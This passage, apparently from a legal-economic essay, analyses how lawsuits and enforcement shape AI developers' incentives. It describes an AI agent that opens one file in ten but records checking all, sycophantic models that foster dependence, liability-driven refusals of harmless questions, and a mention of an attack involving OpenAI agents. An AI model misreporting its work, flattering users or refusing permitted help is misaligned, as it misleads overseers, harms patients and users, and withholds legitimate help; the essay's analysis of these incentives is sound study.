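Claims about defective design give companies a reason to change the product. A company can respond to claims about missing warnings by adding a sentence at the bottom of the screen, and to deception claims by making its advertising vaguer. Of the changes in the table, the updates to how ChatGPT and Character.AI reply are the clearest improvements in behaviour. Parental controls let a parent intervene when the system fails. Character.AI's ban protects minors by keeping them away from the chatbot, which can still talk to a vulnerable 19-year-old as it did before.

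There is surprisingly little evidence that lawsuits have led to more warnings. ChatGPT for Teens regularly reminds users that it is an AI, but medical disclaimers almost disappeared from chatbots' answers between 2022 and 2025, while lawsuits over AI were multiplying. Developers may have judged that users disliked the disclaimers and that including them would not help much in court.

Refusals are a more serious risk, because a developer pays for harmful answers but receives only a small part of the benefit of good ones. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot whether they can take two medicines together. Good answers save them $100 each in time and doctors' fees, or about $1 million in total, but one person gets a wrong answer and suffers a $500,000 injury. People are better off overall if the chatbot answers, but a developer that earns one cent per answer makes only $100. With strict liability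 and a q of 20%, its expected liability is $100,000, so it has a strong reason to refuse all 10,000 questions.

Nobody can sue because a chatbot refused a harmless question, so the courts will not correct needless refusals. Competition may, since users can switch to a chatbot that answers. But competition can also reward developers for sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its users. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' complaints in October cite sycophancy and ChatGPT's mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. If agreeable models keep customers longer, a developer will need to face fairly high expected liability before it gives up the extra revenue.

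Discovery also gives AI developers a reason to test less or keep fewer records, though the evidence that they do this is mixed. Developers might also train a model to avoid the phrases that look worst in a legal complaint. That could be an improvement if those phrases are what hurt people, but it would not help a user who is harmed because the model politely agrees with everything he says.

### Which law reaches which harm

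The strength of these incentives depends on the harm. In the model, q is highest when the injury is visible and the injured person has kept a record of the conversation.

| Harm | Main legal routes | Why a company may still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to an individual | Negligence and product liability | Causation is hard to prove, and the defendant may be bankrupt or uninsured |
| Biased decisions | Private discrimination suits; state civil rights agencies | Applicants may not know that software was involved, and the EEOC no longer brings disparate-impact cases |
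| Small losses spread over many people | State attorneys general; class actions | No single victim will sue, and arbitration clauses often ban group claims |
| Catastrophe | Public nuisance and other suits by states before it happens; tort law afterwards | The damages would exceed what any developer owns |
| Hidden misbehaviour that has not yet hurt anyone | Deception law, if the company made a specific claim; contract | There are no damages to claim, and often nobody knows |

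Public enforcement matters when individual losses are small. If a shopping agent overcharges a million people by $3 each, they lose $3 million in total, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $3. If the customers are in California and the state treats each overcharge as a violation, the maximum penalty is $2,500 × 1,000,000 = $2.5 billion. The company faces either no liability or a possible penalty hundreds of times larger than the harm, depending on whether an attorney general notices the overcharges. A judge would almost certainly impose much less than the maximum, but the company cannot predict the amount.

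The state rules that require employers to keep records for several years help with biased decisions, because they make it more likely that evidence will still exist if a rejected applicant sues.

The lawsuits most useful against catastrophes are those brought before anything irreversible happens. In its case over the Hugging Face attack, California seeks orders about how OpenAI tests its agents, and Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's complaint has a separate count on testing autonomous agents. A judge who granted such an order would be doing part of a regulator's job, but the order would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would have to rely on the two sides' experts to decide what safe testing requires.

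Hidden misbehaviour is the least likely to lead to legal action. The health insurer's agent, for example, opens one file in ten but records that it checked them all. If it handles 50,000 files a year, it leaves 45,000 unopened. If one in 5,000 of those contains something that would have changed the decision, about nine patients a year get the wrong decision. They may sue, but they would first have to suspect that nobody had read their files, and most people would assume that somebody had.

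A contract can deal with this before a patient is hurt. The insurer could require the vendor to compare the agent's records with what it actually did every month and to report any mismatch. If the vendor failed to do so, the insurer could cancel the contract or claim a refund. But patients are not parties to that contract and usually cannot enforce it. An insurer that saves money because its agent reads fewer files may also decide not to require these checks.
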